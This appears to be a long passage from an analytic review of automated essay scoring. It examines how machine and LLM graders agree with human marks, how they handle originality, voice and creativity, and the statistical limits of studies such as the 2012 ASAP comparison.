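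Another problem is that the definition of a true score makes the majority's taste the standard. If one grader in five would give an essay a 6 and the other four would give it a 3, its true score is 3.6. The 6 counts as an error of 2.4 points, even if that grader consistently values originality and has good reasons for it. If nearly all graders dislike unconventional essays, their dislike lowers those essays' true scores. Uto warns that if graders share a bias, an ideal scorer may not reach the calculated limit. So a scorer that treated original essays more fairly than the graders did would agree with them less.

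Some developers use a measure that allows for grader error. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) estimates how much of the variation in true scores a machine's scores explain, which requires more than one human mark per essay. This measure doesn't count a grader's random error against the machine, but the true score it estimates is still an average of graders' opinions.

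### Originality depends on the other essays

Suppose one letter in a thousand argues that children need boredom. A popular video then spreads the argument, and the next year 300 in a thousand make it. An identical letter is far less original in the second year. A scorer that calculates a mark from the text alone gives it the same mark both times, so the mark cannot reflect the change in originality.

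A trained scorer retains some information about other essays in its weights, which reflect the patterns that went with high marks in the training essays. These weights do not change when new essays come in. Most scorers have little other information. Li and Ng note that the great majority of models built for a single essay task receive neither the task nor the rubric. E-rater did compare each essay's vocabulary with that of earlier essays, but it did so to reward resemblance to the best ones.

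With a stored collection of essays on the same task, a program could count how many other students had used an idea. The program would have to recognize the idea in different words, and the essays would have to come from comparable students, since an argument that is new to 13-year-olds may be stale to undergraduates. The program would also need a separate way to judge whether the idea works, because an off-topic paragraph about tax law would be rare too. Systems built to score originality use rarity measures of this kind. Human graders build up a rough collection in memory as they read, though they mark the first few essays without it.

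### If graders reward originality

A trained scorer will reward originality provided that human graders reward it consistently and the model can detect it in the text. Suppose three-quarters of the unusual essays get a 6 and the rest a 2. Their average is 5, so a model that could recognize only that an essay was unusual would give each of them a 5, including the failures. If it could also detect what made some of them work, it could give each essay the mark it deserved. Training on squared error encourages the model to make this distinction, because an essay misjudged by two points adds 4 to the total error, eight times as much as an ordinary essay in the kappa example.

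A model trained to predict human scores can learn to reward originality only if those scores reward it and the model can detect it. The first condition is hard to meet when the rubric gives no credit for an uncommon idea, as with the letters about computers. Some early systems could not meet the second. Taghipour and Ng's network, for example, could not tell one rare word from another. Scorers built on pretrained models such as BERT have a better chance, but they still need enough original essays with reliable marks to learn from.

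### Prompted language models

A prompted language model does not learn from graders' marks, so squared-error training cannot pull its scores for unusual essays toward an average, and noise in the marks cannot affect what it learns. The limit on correlation still applies when researchers compare its scores with a human's, because the derivation covers any prediction from the text. Human marks can also influence the grader through its instructions. Corsi and colleagues chose theirs by how closely each version matched human marks, and a few unusual assignments would have had little effect on that choice.

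A model that hasn't been trained to predict human scores may still give a narrow range of marks. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), a study of graduate students' academic English, human and language model marks both clustered heavily around their averages.

A broadly trained model may also be able to estimate which ideas are common without a reference collection. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to name US states with a probability for each. The probabilities closely matched how often the states appear in a large public collection of training text. But when the researchers just asked for a state, the model kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. The plain request did not bring out the model's information about what was common, so a rubric might have to instruct the model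 to estimate how common an essay's argument is. Even then, general text is an imperfect guide to what this year's students wrote, especially if they all had the same lesson.

The same training might bias a model toward familiar writing. A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then usually tune it on human preferences between possible replies. Zhang and colleagues tested whether those preferences favor typical text. They took 6,874 pairs of replies that people had rated equally correct and fitted the equation

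$$\text{rating}=\text{merit}+\alpha\log(\text{probability of the reply})+\text{noise}$$

where the probability came from a model without preference tuning. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one such model and 0.65 with another, so people gave higher ratings to the more predictable replies. However, equally correct replies can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more predictable.

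It also matters whose preferences a model learns. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), experts rated stories by people 1.25 points higher for creativity than stories by language models on a five-point scale. Non-experts favored the language models' stories by 1.19 points, and language model judges favored them by 1.85 points.

Some studies have found that the models themselves favor familiar text. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) compared how people and open models up to Llama 3.1 chose between chatbot replies. Most of the models favored predictable text more strongly than people did, whether or not they had generated it. *OffsetBias* (2024) reports that judge models favored familiar content over a reply that followed the instruction more exactly when the questions were about idioms or well-known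 facts.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, directly tested whether tuning causes models to prefer more predictable writing. They compared untuned and successively tuned versions of two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. At each stage, the models wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Tuning made the stories more predictable, by 7 to 9% for OLMo-2 and about 24% for Zephyr. But when the models were asked which story was better, their preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point. Because it used only ten story topics, the study could not rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

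When asked which story was more creative, the tuned models could no longer reliably tell a story from the same words in random order, and one model chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. These models had seven billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, and they compared stories instead of marking essays. Still, the result is a reason to test how a grader handles the word "creative" before using that word in a rubric.

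Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried to produce stories that were less predictable but just as good, and mostly failed. In a blind reading of eight pairs, three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones. Marking down surprising text may therefore be justified if the text is incoherent. Researchers need essays that are both surprising and good to show that a grader is biased against originality.

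### What each argument predicts

If the main problem is that a trained scorer averages the scores given to unusual essays, it should mark the successful ones too low and the failed ones too high. If it marks both too low, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in a feature that rewards resemblance to the top essays. Unusual essays are rare, so they have little effect on kappa, the measure of agreement with human graders. Two scorers with equal kappas could therefore treat these essays very differently, and the difference would show only if their results were reported separately.

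If machines match creativity ratings less well than other ratings because of noise in the human ratings, the difference should shrink when researchers average more graders or correct for reliability, whereas some difference should remain if the machines cannot detect creativity. A scorer that processes one essay at a time should give an argument the same mark however many students used it, while graders who have read all the essays may tire of it.

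To test whether a language model prompted to grade essays is biased toward familiar text, researchers can replace a common idea in an essay with an uncommon one that is equally well argued. If the model has this bias, it should give the revised essay a lower mark. If preference tuning causes the bias, the mark should drop more than it does with the same model before tuning.

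## How closely machine scores agree with human scores

The best-known evidence that software can mark essays as well as people comes from the 2012 demonstration that opened the ASAP competition. Mark Shermis, then dean of education at the University of Akron, and Ben Hamner, a data scientist, compared nine scoring systems, including those of ETS, Pearson and CTB/McGraw-Hill, with the readers who had marked the essays for state tests. They concluded that the systems could produce scores similar to human ones. In a press release quoted by Education Week (2012), project co-director Tom Vander Ark said the demonstration had shown "conclusively" that such systems were accurate.

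In *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, which dates from 2013, Perelman (2024) argues that the data do not support this conclusion and that Shermis and Hamner should consider retracting the study.

### The 2012 comparison and its critic

The collection held 22,029 essays on eight tasks. The developers trained their systems on 60% of them. The published comparison used a test set of 4,343 essays, with 304 to 601 per task. The table shows kappas that Perelman took from the study. Task 2 appears twice because its readers gave two marks.

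| Task | Official mark | Kappa between two readers | Median machine's kappa with the official mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum of two readers' marks | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 2, ideas, organization, style and voice | First reader's mark | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2, grammar and spelling | First reader's mark | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 3 | Higher of two marks | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 4 | Higher of two marks | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 5 | Higher of two marks | 0.74 | 0.81 |
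| 6 | Higher of two marks | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 7 | Sum of two readers' marks | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 8 | Sum, sometimes settled by a third reader | 0.61 | 0.68 |

(The study's description of tasks 3 and 4 does not mention the "higher of two" rule, but Perelman found it in the training data.)

On five of the nine rows, the typical machine has a higher kappa than the human readers. But Shermis and Hamner measured the readers' agreement with each other and the machines' agreement with the official mark, which on most tasks depended on both readings. Perelman compares this to hiring a marker by testing one applicant against a single colleague's marks and a second against the higher of two colleagues' marks, after telling only the second applicant that the higher mark would count.

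A mark that combines two readings is also easier to predict than a single one. For the tasks that used a sum, it is possible to estimate how much this helped the machines. If two readers' marks correlate at $r$, the reliability of a single mark is $r$ and that of the sum is $2r/(1+r)$. A machine's correlation with its target is proportional to the square root of the target's reliability, so

$$\text{correlation with one reader} = \text{correlation with the sum}\times\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

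On task 1, the two readers' scores correlated at 0.73 with each other. The median machine's scores correlated at 0.80 with the sum of the readers' scores, which implies a correlation of 0.74 with a single reader. The same calculation gives 0.72 on task 7 and 0.63 on task 8, where the readers correlated with each other at 0.72 and 0.61. Perelman is right that the comparison with the sum favored the machines, but in a fairer comparison, the typical machine agreed with a reader about as well as a second reader did on these three tasks.

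The Task 2 results need no correction, because the official mark was the first reader's. The second reader had a higher kappa than any of the nine machines on both of the task's marks. Task 2 was a traditional persuasive task, and one of its marks covered ideas, style and voice, so it comes closest in the study to a fair test on the kind of writing that critics worry about.

Perelman also points out that the human readers gave identical marks more often than the machines matched the official mark. On task 1, the figures were 64% for the readers and 44% for the median machine. The comparison is unfair to the machines, though, because each reader chose among six marks, while the official mark was a sum with 11 possible values.

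Shermis and Hamner reported no tests of statistical significance. Nine machines, nine sets of marks and five measures make 405 figures, and some will look impressive by luck, especially if a reader picks out the best machine on each task. Medians are less affected by luck, but they hide large differences between products. On task 7, for example, the machines' kappas ranged from 0.58 to 0.84.

The choice of tasks limits what the study can show about originality. The rubrics for tasks 3 to 6 rewarded understanding of a text. In task 6, students had to describe the obstacles that the builders of the Empire State Building faced in trying to let airships dock there, and the scoring notes listed the acceptable answers, such as flammable gases and violent air currents. Perelman thought a simple program could score the answers well by looking for key phrases. An original answer would probably have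 been wrong. The organizers had also removed the paragraph breaks from every essay, so no machine could take account of paragraphing.

Inside Higher Ed reported on the critique when Perelman presented it at a conference of writing teachers. According to Perelman, Shermis told the press in 2013 that the major vendors had agreed to take part only if no statistical tests were run. Shermis published a further version of the study in a peer-reviewed journal in 2014. *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, a critique dealing with Australia's national school tests, notes that this version ended with a fairly long list of limitations.

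### The 0.70 minimum

The most widely cited rule for deciding when a machine scorer is good enough to use comes from a framework that David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer of ETS published in 2012. Under this rule, the kappa between machine and human marks should be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two human readers. The average machine mark should also be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human mark.

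Perelman explains the choice of 0.70 by squaring it. If machine marks correlate with human marks at 0.70, they account for 0.49, or about half, of the variation in the human marks. (Kappa equals the correlation only if the two sets of marks have the same average and spread.) The 2012 results were mixed by this standard. Of the 81 machine kappas, 28 fell below 0.70, compared with one of the nine human kappas. The median machine reached 0.70 on seven of the nine sets of marks, and on both marks for task 2 it was 0.10 below the human readers, the largest gap permitted.

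The 0.70 minimum for kappa is a convention, and how strict it is depends on the task. On task 8, two trained readers had a kappa of only 0.61, so a machine that agreed with one reader as well as the other reader did would fail. On task 4, where the readers reached 0.85, a machine could pass and still be clearly worse than a person, which is why the framework also limits how far machine-human agreement can fall below agreement between humans. A developer can meet all the framework's numerical conditions without checking how the scorer treats unusual essays, which are too rare to change kappa much.

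Li and colleagues still used 0.70 as the preferred minimum in their December 2025 synthesis of studies of prompted language models, and many of the results they collected fell below it.

### Language models with a rubric and no training

Li and colleagues gathered 65 studies published between January 2022 and August 2025. Thirty-eight reported kappas, which ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and most were above 0.30. Another 22 reported correlations, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.91. Li and colleagues did not calculate an average, because some studies reported only their best result while others reported every combination of model and instructions tested.

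Agreement could vary nearly as much within a single study. In one from 2024, kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the instructions and the essays. A claim that "language models agree with human graders" therefore means little unless it specifies all three.

Li and colleagues noticed a few tendencies but did not test them systematically. GPT-4 usually agreed with people better than GPT-3.5 did. Agreement was higher when the instructions contained a detailed rubric and example essays. It was also higher on public collections such as ASAP than on smaller sets of classroom writing. One possible reason is that the ASAP essays and their marks have been online since 2012, so a model's training data may have included them. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which newer models have since replaced. Of the 65 studies, 55 dealt with writing in language-learning contexts, so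 they provide less evidence about essays in subjects such as history or biology.

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open models under fixed conditions: three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. One of their essay collections was ASAP 2.0, a newer set of 24,728 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, each with a single mark from 1 to 6. The models saw no marked examples, and their instructions gave either the scale alone or the full rubric.

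| Model | Kappa, scale only | Kappa, full rubric | Average error, full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.50 | 0.59 | −0.34 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.14 | 0.26 | −1.11 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.68 |

(The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. A negative error means that the model marked more harshly than people did.)

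The largest model agreed with human graders no better than one a sixth of its size, and the GPT-OSS models, which are newer than Llama 3.1, did much worse. General ability evidently does not guarantee this agreement. The full rubric helped every model on this task. When the models had to mark several traits separately, agreement was lower, and the full rubric usually reduced it further.

Some of the disagreement arises because a model is harsher or more lenient than people on average. A school can measure this difference by having people mark some of the same essays, then adjust all the model's marks by the same amount. In half of the ASAP 2.0 conditions that Kucia and colleagues examined, ten essays were enough to establish that the model was harsher or more lenient than people. A uniform adjustment doesn't correct the mark of an essay that the model has misjudged relative to the others.

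### Psychology assignments at three universities

In March 2026, Corsi and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark coursework and examination answers that counted toward a psychology degree. These assignments are closer to ordinary academic writing than the short essays on set topics used in school tests. The agreement figures come from the 608 assignments not used to choose the models' instructions.

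Averaging the models' marks produced the best kappas, which were 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. But no average was reliably better than the best single model. With the same kind of instructions, GPT-5.4 had the highest kappa of the three models at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities, so whether it looked fairly good or poor depended on the university.

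Corsi and colleagues found that differences in students' grades accounted for only about an eighth of the gap in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. Grades contributed because marks at Manchester Metropolitan were more spread out and the models were least accurate at the ends of the scale. The rest of the gap arose because the models marked Manchester Metropolitan work less accurately than Cambridge work in the same grade band. The study could not establish whether the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking was responsible.

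All three models compressed the marks toward the low 60s. Where a human gave one assignment ten points more than another, a model typically gave it only 2.5 to 3 points more. On average, the models' marks were 11.6 points too high for work that humans had marked below 50 and 11.9 points too low for First-class work, which in Britain means 70 or above.

Some squeezing would appear with any independent marker. A very high mark is partly luck, so a second marker will tend to give the same assignment a lower one. If two markers use the same spread of marks, each point of difference in one's marks predicts a difference in the other's equal to the correlation between them. On compulsory psychology courses in Britain, the published correlations between markers start at 0.47, so a ten-point difference in one marker's scores should correspond to a difference of at least 4.7 points in another's. The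 models' 2.5 to 3 points are well below that. But markers on optional courses agreed less closely, sometimes with no significant correlation, so noise in the human marks could still account for much of the squeezing.

Having several models mark the same work, as developers often suggest, would not have cancelled out their mistakes here, because the mistakes were too alike. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. The models also agreed with one another most closely at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers. A good assignment that gets a low mark from one model is therefore likely to get a low mark from the others too.

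Adding 3.9 points to each of Claude's marks raised kappa across the three universities from 0.39 to 0.46 and reduced the average error from 7.4 points to 6.7. Also stretching the marks to match the human spread raised kappa further, to 0.49, but increased the average error to 7.6 points, because it magnified Claude's mistakes along with its correct distinctions. Someone choosing between these versions by kappa alone would pick the marks that were further from the human ones on average.

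Instructions did not have consistent effects either. The full rubric made Gemini's marks less accurate by 1.3 points and made no real difference to Claude's or GPT's. Telling the models not to squeeze marks into a narrow range did not improve any model's marking. These results conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that detailed rubrics tended to help. They suggest that a university would have to test its own combination of model, instructions and assignments, and retest it whenever the model changed.

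### Judging essays in pairs

No More Marking, a British company that sells writing assessment to schools, found that language models made baffling errors when they gave each piece of writing a mark. It switched to comparative judgment, in which a judge reads two pieces and decides which is better, and a statistical model combines many such decisions into a scale. The company's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports results for about 70,000 pieces by pupils in Years 7 to 9 (ages 11 to 14) at 177 secondary schools. Teachers made 133,983 decisions, and the AI judges agreed with 83% of them. The company says this is similar to the usual rate of agreement between its human judges.

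Tossing a coin would match 50% of the decisions, so 83% is not directly comparable with a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. As a rough guide, two sets of normally distributed marks that correlate at 0.86 will put 83% of randomly chosen pairs in the same order. The percentage also depends on the pairs, since it is easy to tell an excellent piece from a very weak one.

Half of the disagreements involved pieces no more than 15 points apart on a scale that runs from about 300 to 700, and only 324 involved a gap of more than 80 points. The company blamed the largest disagreement on the teacher, who seemed to have undervalued a good piece in poor handwriting that the AI had transcribed accurately. It says that all the really big disagreements so far have been human errors, and that some smaller ones were AI errors.

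These results are much better than those of Corsi and colleagues, and they come from a far larger sample. However, the company was evaluating its own product, and it decided which side was wrong in each large disagreement. The writing was also different, and comparing two pieces may be easier than placing one on a 100-point scale.

Unlike most scorers, a judge in comparative judgment sees another essay on the same task, but one essay is too few to show whether an idea is uncommon. If teachers and AI judges both prefer a fluent, conventional essay to a rougher one with a fresh idea, that counts as agreement.

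### Essay length

Attali and Burstein conceded that essay length alone correlates with human scores almost as well as two graders' scores correlate with each other. The ASAP 2.0 essays support this, since Kucia and colleagues found that the human scores correlated at 0.71 with word count.

A program could count the words in each of these essays and rescale the counts to match the average and spread of the human marks. Its kappa would equal its correlation, 0.71, or be slightly lower after rounding to whole marks. That is close to the minimum ETS researchers set for operational use, and higher than the 0.60 of the best language model in the study. The comparison slightly favors the word counter, which needs human marks to set its scale, while the model used none. But the word counter would give a brilliant letter and a dull one of the same length the same mark, and this flaw would not be visible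 from its kappa.

Length predicts essay scores mainly in timed tests. A student with 25 minutes and plenty to say writes more than one who is stuck, so length partly reflects fluency and preparation. Perelman found that length matters less when students have more time. He also cites a study of untimed psychology essays, limited to 1,250 words, in which length accounted for only 1.7% of the variation in grades. High agreement on timed essays may therefore be a poor guide to how well a machine would grade coursework.

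On ASAP 2.0, scores from Llama 3.1 70B correlated less strongly with essay length (0.47) than human scores did (0.71). Kucia and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model followed the content of the rubric more strictly and did not treat length as quality.

The model's marks correlated less with length than the human marks did (0.47 compared with 0.71), but this does not by itself show that the model discounted length. A simpler explanation, that the model's marks contain a lot of unrelated variation, fits the numbers about as well. Such variation weakens a correlation with anything, including length. The model's marks correlated with the human marks at roughly 0.6. If they were related to length only through what they shared with the human marks, their correlation with length would be about 0.6 × 0.71, or 0.43, which is close to the observed figure.

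This was the only one of the three collections where the model's marks correlated less with length than the human marks did. On ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by students learning English, the correlation was 0.33 for the model's marks and 0.18 for the human marks. On DREsS, another collection of learners' essays, the figures were nearly equal, at 0.39 and 0.37.

### Agreeing for different reasons

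High agreement is good evidence that a grader ranks ordinary essays much as people do, which is a large part of what many tests require. But a grader can do this using criteria no teacher would accept, as the word counter shows. Two recent studies have investigated what language models base their marks on.

Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each psychology assignment, including its length, the variety of its vocabulary and the complexity of its sentences, and condensed them into six measures. These measures and the university together accounted for 11% of the variation in human marks and 32 to 37% of the variation in each model's marks. Random error in the human marks would lower the human figure, but it may not explain the whole gap. If the human marks had a reliability of 0.47, the measures and the university would account for about 24% of the variation in the markers' true scores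 (0.111 / 0.47).

Human and machine marks both rose with essay length and richer vocabulary. Machine marks also rose with sentence complexity, which had no detectable relation to human marks. A language model might therefore mark down a sharp argument for its plain sentences when a human marker would not. However, this is a correlation, and the models may have rewarded some unmeasured quality that accompanies complex sentences.

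A more direct approach is to compare the reasons graders give. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) had seven models mark 30 emails about climate change that American college students had written in Chinese. The models, all now several generations old, included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5. Each model received a few marked examples. The models and one of the two human raters explained their marks. GPT-4o's kappas with the two raters were 0.86 and 0.90, about the same as the 0.87 between the raters. Gemini 1.5's were only 0.44 and 0.46.

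Hua and colleagues then measured how similar each model's explanations were to the human rater's by turning the explanations into vectors and calculating the cosine between them. When a model and the rater gave an email the same mark, the average cosine ranged from 0.43 for GPT-4 to 0.60 for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. GPT-4o, which agreed best with the rater on marks, averaged only 0.45.

For most of the models Hua and colleagues tested, the average cosine similarity between explanations was slightly higher when the marks differed by one point than when they were identical. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was 0.62 with a one-point difference and 0.57 with none. The paper nonetheless concludes that explanations were more alike when the marks matched. Most of these averages come from 10 to 20 emails, so the differences may be due to chance. Cosine similarity is also an imprecise measure, since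 two graders can give the same reason in different words. Still, the data provide no evidence that models that gave the same mark as the rater did so for the same reasons.

Studies of agreement could reveal more about how machines score original essays if someone first rated the essays for originality. Corsi and colleagues could show that the models undervalued First-class assignments because every assignment had a human mark, but none had an originality rating. It is therefore unclear whether the 12 points that First-class work lost on average came mostly from assignments with unusual arguments, or whether the models marked down conventional First-class work just as heavily.

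## Scores for voice and creativity, from machines and from people

In some essay collections, people have marked qualities such as voice and creativity separately, and machines usually match these marks less closely than they match overall marks. The software may fail to detect these qualities, or the human marks may be too inconsistent for any system to learn from. The human marks may also depend so heavily on an essay's general quality that there is little else to learn.

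### Voice marks on the ASAP essays

Essay datasets rarely include scores for voice. *Beyond the Gold Standard in Analytic Automated Essay Scoring* (Gaudeau, 2025) compares five public collections of English essays with trait scores. Together they use 34 trait names, but only the ASAP data, with its ASAP++ additions, includes voice. None has a trait called originality or creativity.

Li and Ng (2025), in *Graph-Based Multi-Trait Essay Scoring*, reported the best average results on the ASAP++ traits at the time. Their neural scorer combines BERT's representation of an essay with hand-designed measurements, and its estimate for each trait can influence its estimates for the others. The table shows the scorer's kappas, the number of essays with each kind of mark, and how closely the human marks for each trait follow the overall human mark.

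| Score | Essays | Kappa with human marks | Correlation of human trait marks with overall marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 12,978 | 0.771 | |
| Keeping to the task | 7,103 | 0.749 | 0.71 |
| Content | 12,978 | 0.742 | 0.70 |
| Narrativity | 7,103 | 0.726 | 0.68 |
| Word choice | 4,306 | 0.709 | 0.73 |
| Style | 1,569 | 0.699 | 0.88 |
| Organization | 5,875 | 0.694 | 0.69 |
| Sentence fluency | 4,306 | 0.692 | 0.69 |
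| Language | 7,103 | 0.687 | 0.64 |
| Conventions | 5,875 | 0.686 | 0.60 |
| Voice | 723 | 0.649 | 0.83 |

Voice has the lowest kappa of the eleven scores. It also had the lowest kappa in five of the six earlier systems that Li and Ng list, ranging from 0.489 to 0.627, while the sixth did slightly worse on conventions. Replacing BERT with any of four newer models for representing text lowered the kappa for voice to between 0.597 and 0.641.

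The comparison with other traits is unfair, though, because only task 8, a narrative task, has voice marks, while the figure for the overall mark is an average across eight tasks. Human readers also agreed least on task 8 in the 2012 demonstration (kappa 0.61), so some of the gap between 0.649 and 0.771 may come from the task. *Beyond Holistic Scores* objects to such averages because traits with the same name can mean different things on different tasks.

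A system can also match human marks for voice fairly well without detecting voice. The rubric defines voice as the commitment, expressiveness and sense of audience that make writing engaging and authentic, but the human marks for it correlate at 0.83 with the overall mark. Suppose a program submitted its estimate of overall quality as its voice mark. If that estimate correlated at 0.77 with the human overall mark, and its errors were unrelated to voice, it would correlate with the human voice marks at about 0.77 × 0.83, or 0.64, which is almost exactly what Li and Ng's system achieved. If the estimate were only as accurate as the median machine's on task 8 in 2012, the correlation would be 0.68 × 0.83, or 0.56, and Li and Ng's higher result would mean their system was detecting something beyond general quality.

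Li and Ng also tested a version in which the estimates for different traits could not influence one another. The kappa for voice fell from 0.649 to 0.593, the largest drop for any trait, so the full system evidently relied on its estimates for other traits to score voice. It may have done so because it could not detect voice directly, or because voice had the fewest training essays and so gained the most from shared information.

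### A Korean rubric with points for creativity

Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, examined a rubric that rewarded creativity. Three university students of Korean language and literature used it to mark 30 argumentative essays in Korean. School students wrote six of the essays, and four language models (GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1) wrote six each. Each source's essays were divided equally among elementary, middle-school and high-school levels. The rubric had 16 criteria worth 100 points in total, including 10 points for creative content and 10 for creative wording.

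The language models' essays averaged 71.79 points and the students' 53.44, a difference of 18.35.

| Criterion | Maximum | Students | Language models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Register suited to the genre | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Paragraph structure | 5 | 2.11 | 4.58 | +2.47 |
| Sentence construction | 10 | 7.00 | 9.15 | +2.15 |
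| Sufficiency of evidence | 5 | 1.89 | 3.94 | +2.06 |
| Depth of evidence | 5 | 1.61 | 3.39 | +1.78 |
| Counterarguments | 5 | 1.56 | 2.96 | +1.40 |
| Relevance of evidence | 5 | 3.44 | 4.83 | +1.39 |
| Keeping to the topic | 5 | 3.67 | 4.97 | +1.31 |
| Consistent position | 5 | 3.56 | 4.72 | +1.17 |
| Links between sentences | 5 | 3.33 | 4.50 | +1.17 |
| Accurate vocabulary | 5 | 4.67 | 4.97 | +0.31 |
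| Avoiding repetition | 5 | 4.22 | 4.17 | −0.06 |
| Creative wording | 10 | 1.39 | 0.64 | −0.75 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |

Spelling and register account for 8.19 points, or 44.7% of the gap. All three readers gave every language model essay full marks for spelling, and they gave full marks for register in 70 of 72 cases. The models also scored higher on paragraph structure, where the rubric's top mark required an introduction, a body and a conclusion.

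Without the formal criteria of spelling and register, the models would still have led by about 10 points, partly because they gave more and deeper evidence. Creative content would have had to count for 70 points instead of 10 for the two groups to score equally. The lead was much smaller at high-school level (8.63 points) than at elementary level (24.75), where the models were compared with young children.

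The students' lead on creative content is less secure than it appears in the table. Readers could give only 0 or 10 for it, and they often disagreed. One of the three readers gave Qwen2's essays a higher average than the students', while the other two put the students first. On natural phrasing, one reader rated all four models above the students, and another gave all six of GPT-4o's essays a zero.

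Park and Han measured agreement between readers with the intraclass correlation, which is like an ordinary correlation but also falls when some readers mark more harshly than others. For a single reader, it was 0.61 for the total score, 0.19 for creative content, 0.16 for creative wording and 0.09 for natural phrasing. Unreliable marks limit how closely any other score can correlate with them, so even a perfect judge of creative content would correlate at only about 0.43 with one reader's marks for it, compared with 0.78 for the total.

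The study has only six student essays. Before marking them, the readers had guessed the sources of 30 other essays, learned the answers and helped write the rubric using features they had noticed. While marking, they also recorded whether they thought a student or a model had written each essay. A reader who suspected a model might have been less willing to call an essay creative. Park and Han therefore present the results as a description of these essays under this rubric and do not claim that students are generally more creative than language models.

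### How far judges agree about creativity

Three readers are a small panel, and creativity researchers usually get better agreement by pooling more judgments. In the consensual assessment technique, experts rate work independently, without a rubric, and researchers average the ratings. The reliability of the averages typically exceeds 0.70 and can reach 0.90.

Individual judges can agree much less than these figures suggest. If the averages of ten judges have a reliability of 0.90, one judge's ratings have a reliability of only about 0.47. By the same formula, ten readers who agreed no better than the Korean students did on creative content would produce averages with a reliability of about 0.69. Readers can therefore share a real standard even when individuals agree little, but measuring that standard precisely takes many readers. An examination board that pays for one or two per essay will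 not get that precision.

Creativity scores also depend on who the judges are. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues had 10 experts and 106 non-experts rate the creativity of 205 poems. The non-experts' ratings were inconsistent with one another and did not match the experts'. Long and Wang reviewed 84 studies and found that judges were consistent about 70% of the time, according to the University of Kansas article *Study finds common creativity assessment in education may not be completely valid*. Long cautions that consistency does not make the ratings valid. Experts who had all learned to admire the same kind of poem would agree with one another but might overlook a new kind.

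Experts sometimes agree about creativity at least as much as they do about other qualities of writing. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which three of a group of ten experts judged each of 48 stories on pass-or-fail tests. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.44 for voice and 0.40 to 0.41 for originality, compared with 0.39 for structure and 0.27 for coherence. It was highest for theme, at 0.66. The paper also cites a study in which experts rating the quality of arguments agreed even less than these experts did on coherence. Judgments of creativity are unusually unreliable mainly when compared with criteria such as spelling, where a reader can count mistakes.

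Two studies of essays suggest that trained or expert judges can agree well. For *Representation-to-Creativity (R2C)*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2025) had three trained evaluators score 5,048 school essays for creativity. Their average Kendall correlation was 0.827, so, ignoring ties, two evaluators would put about 91% of essay pairs in the same order.

However, the creativity score was the average of marks for nine traits. Four were novelty of ideas, structure, expression and perspective. Another four were richness of content, logic, cohesion, and accurate, grammatical wording, and the ninth combined fun and persuasiveness. An essay with 2s for novelty and 5s for the second group gets the same score as one with those marks reversed, if the ninth mark is equal. High agreement on the average could therefore come largely from agreement on general writing quality.

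The other study, *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), describes 370 college admissions essays, each rated by at least three of 22 creativity researchers. The scores from a model trained on some of these ratings correlated at 0.82 with the average expert rating on 111 other essays, so the experts evidently shared a standard that software could learn. Because reliability limits how high such a correlation can be, the average ratings must have had a reliability of about 0.67 or more (0.82 squared), allowing for some luck in the sample. If exactly three experts had rated each essay, this would imply a reliability of at least 0.40 for a single expert, about twice the Korean figure.

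### What human graders reward

Experts' shared standard for creativity may depend less on ideas than the word implies. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues studied personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release in 2022. The later statements used more varied words but expressed less varied ideas, and raters judged them more creative. In the statistical analysis, the effect of varied wording outweighed that of narrower ideas for both human and AI raters, even when they considered many essays together. A column in the newspaper To Vima reports that variety of wording was the best predictor of the experts' creativity ratings, ahead of measures of how varied or distinctive the ideas were.

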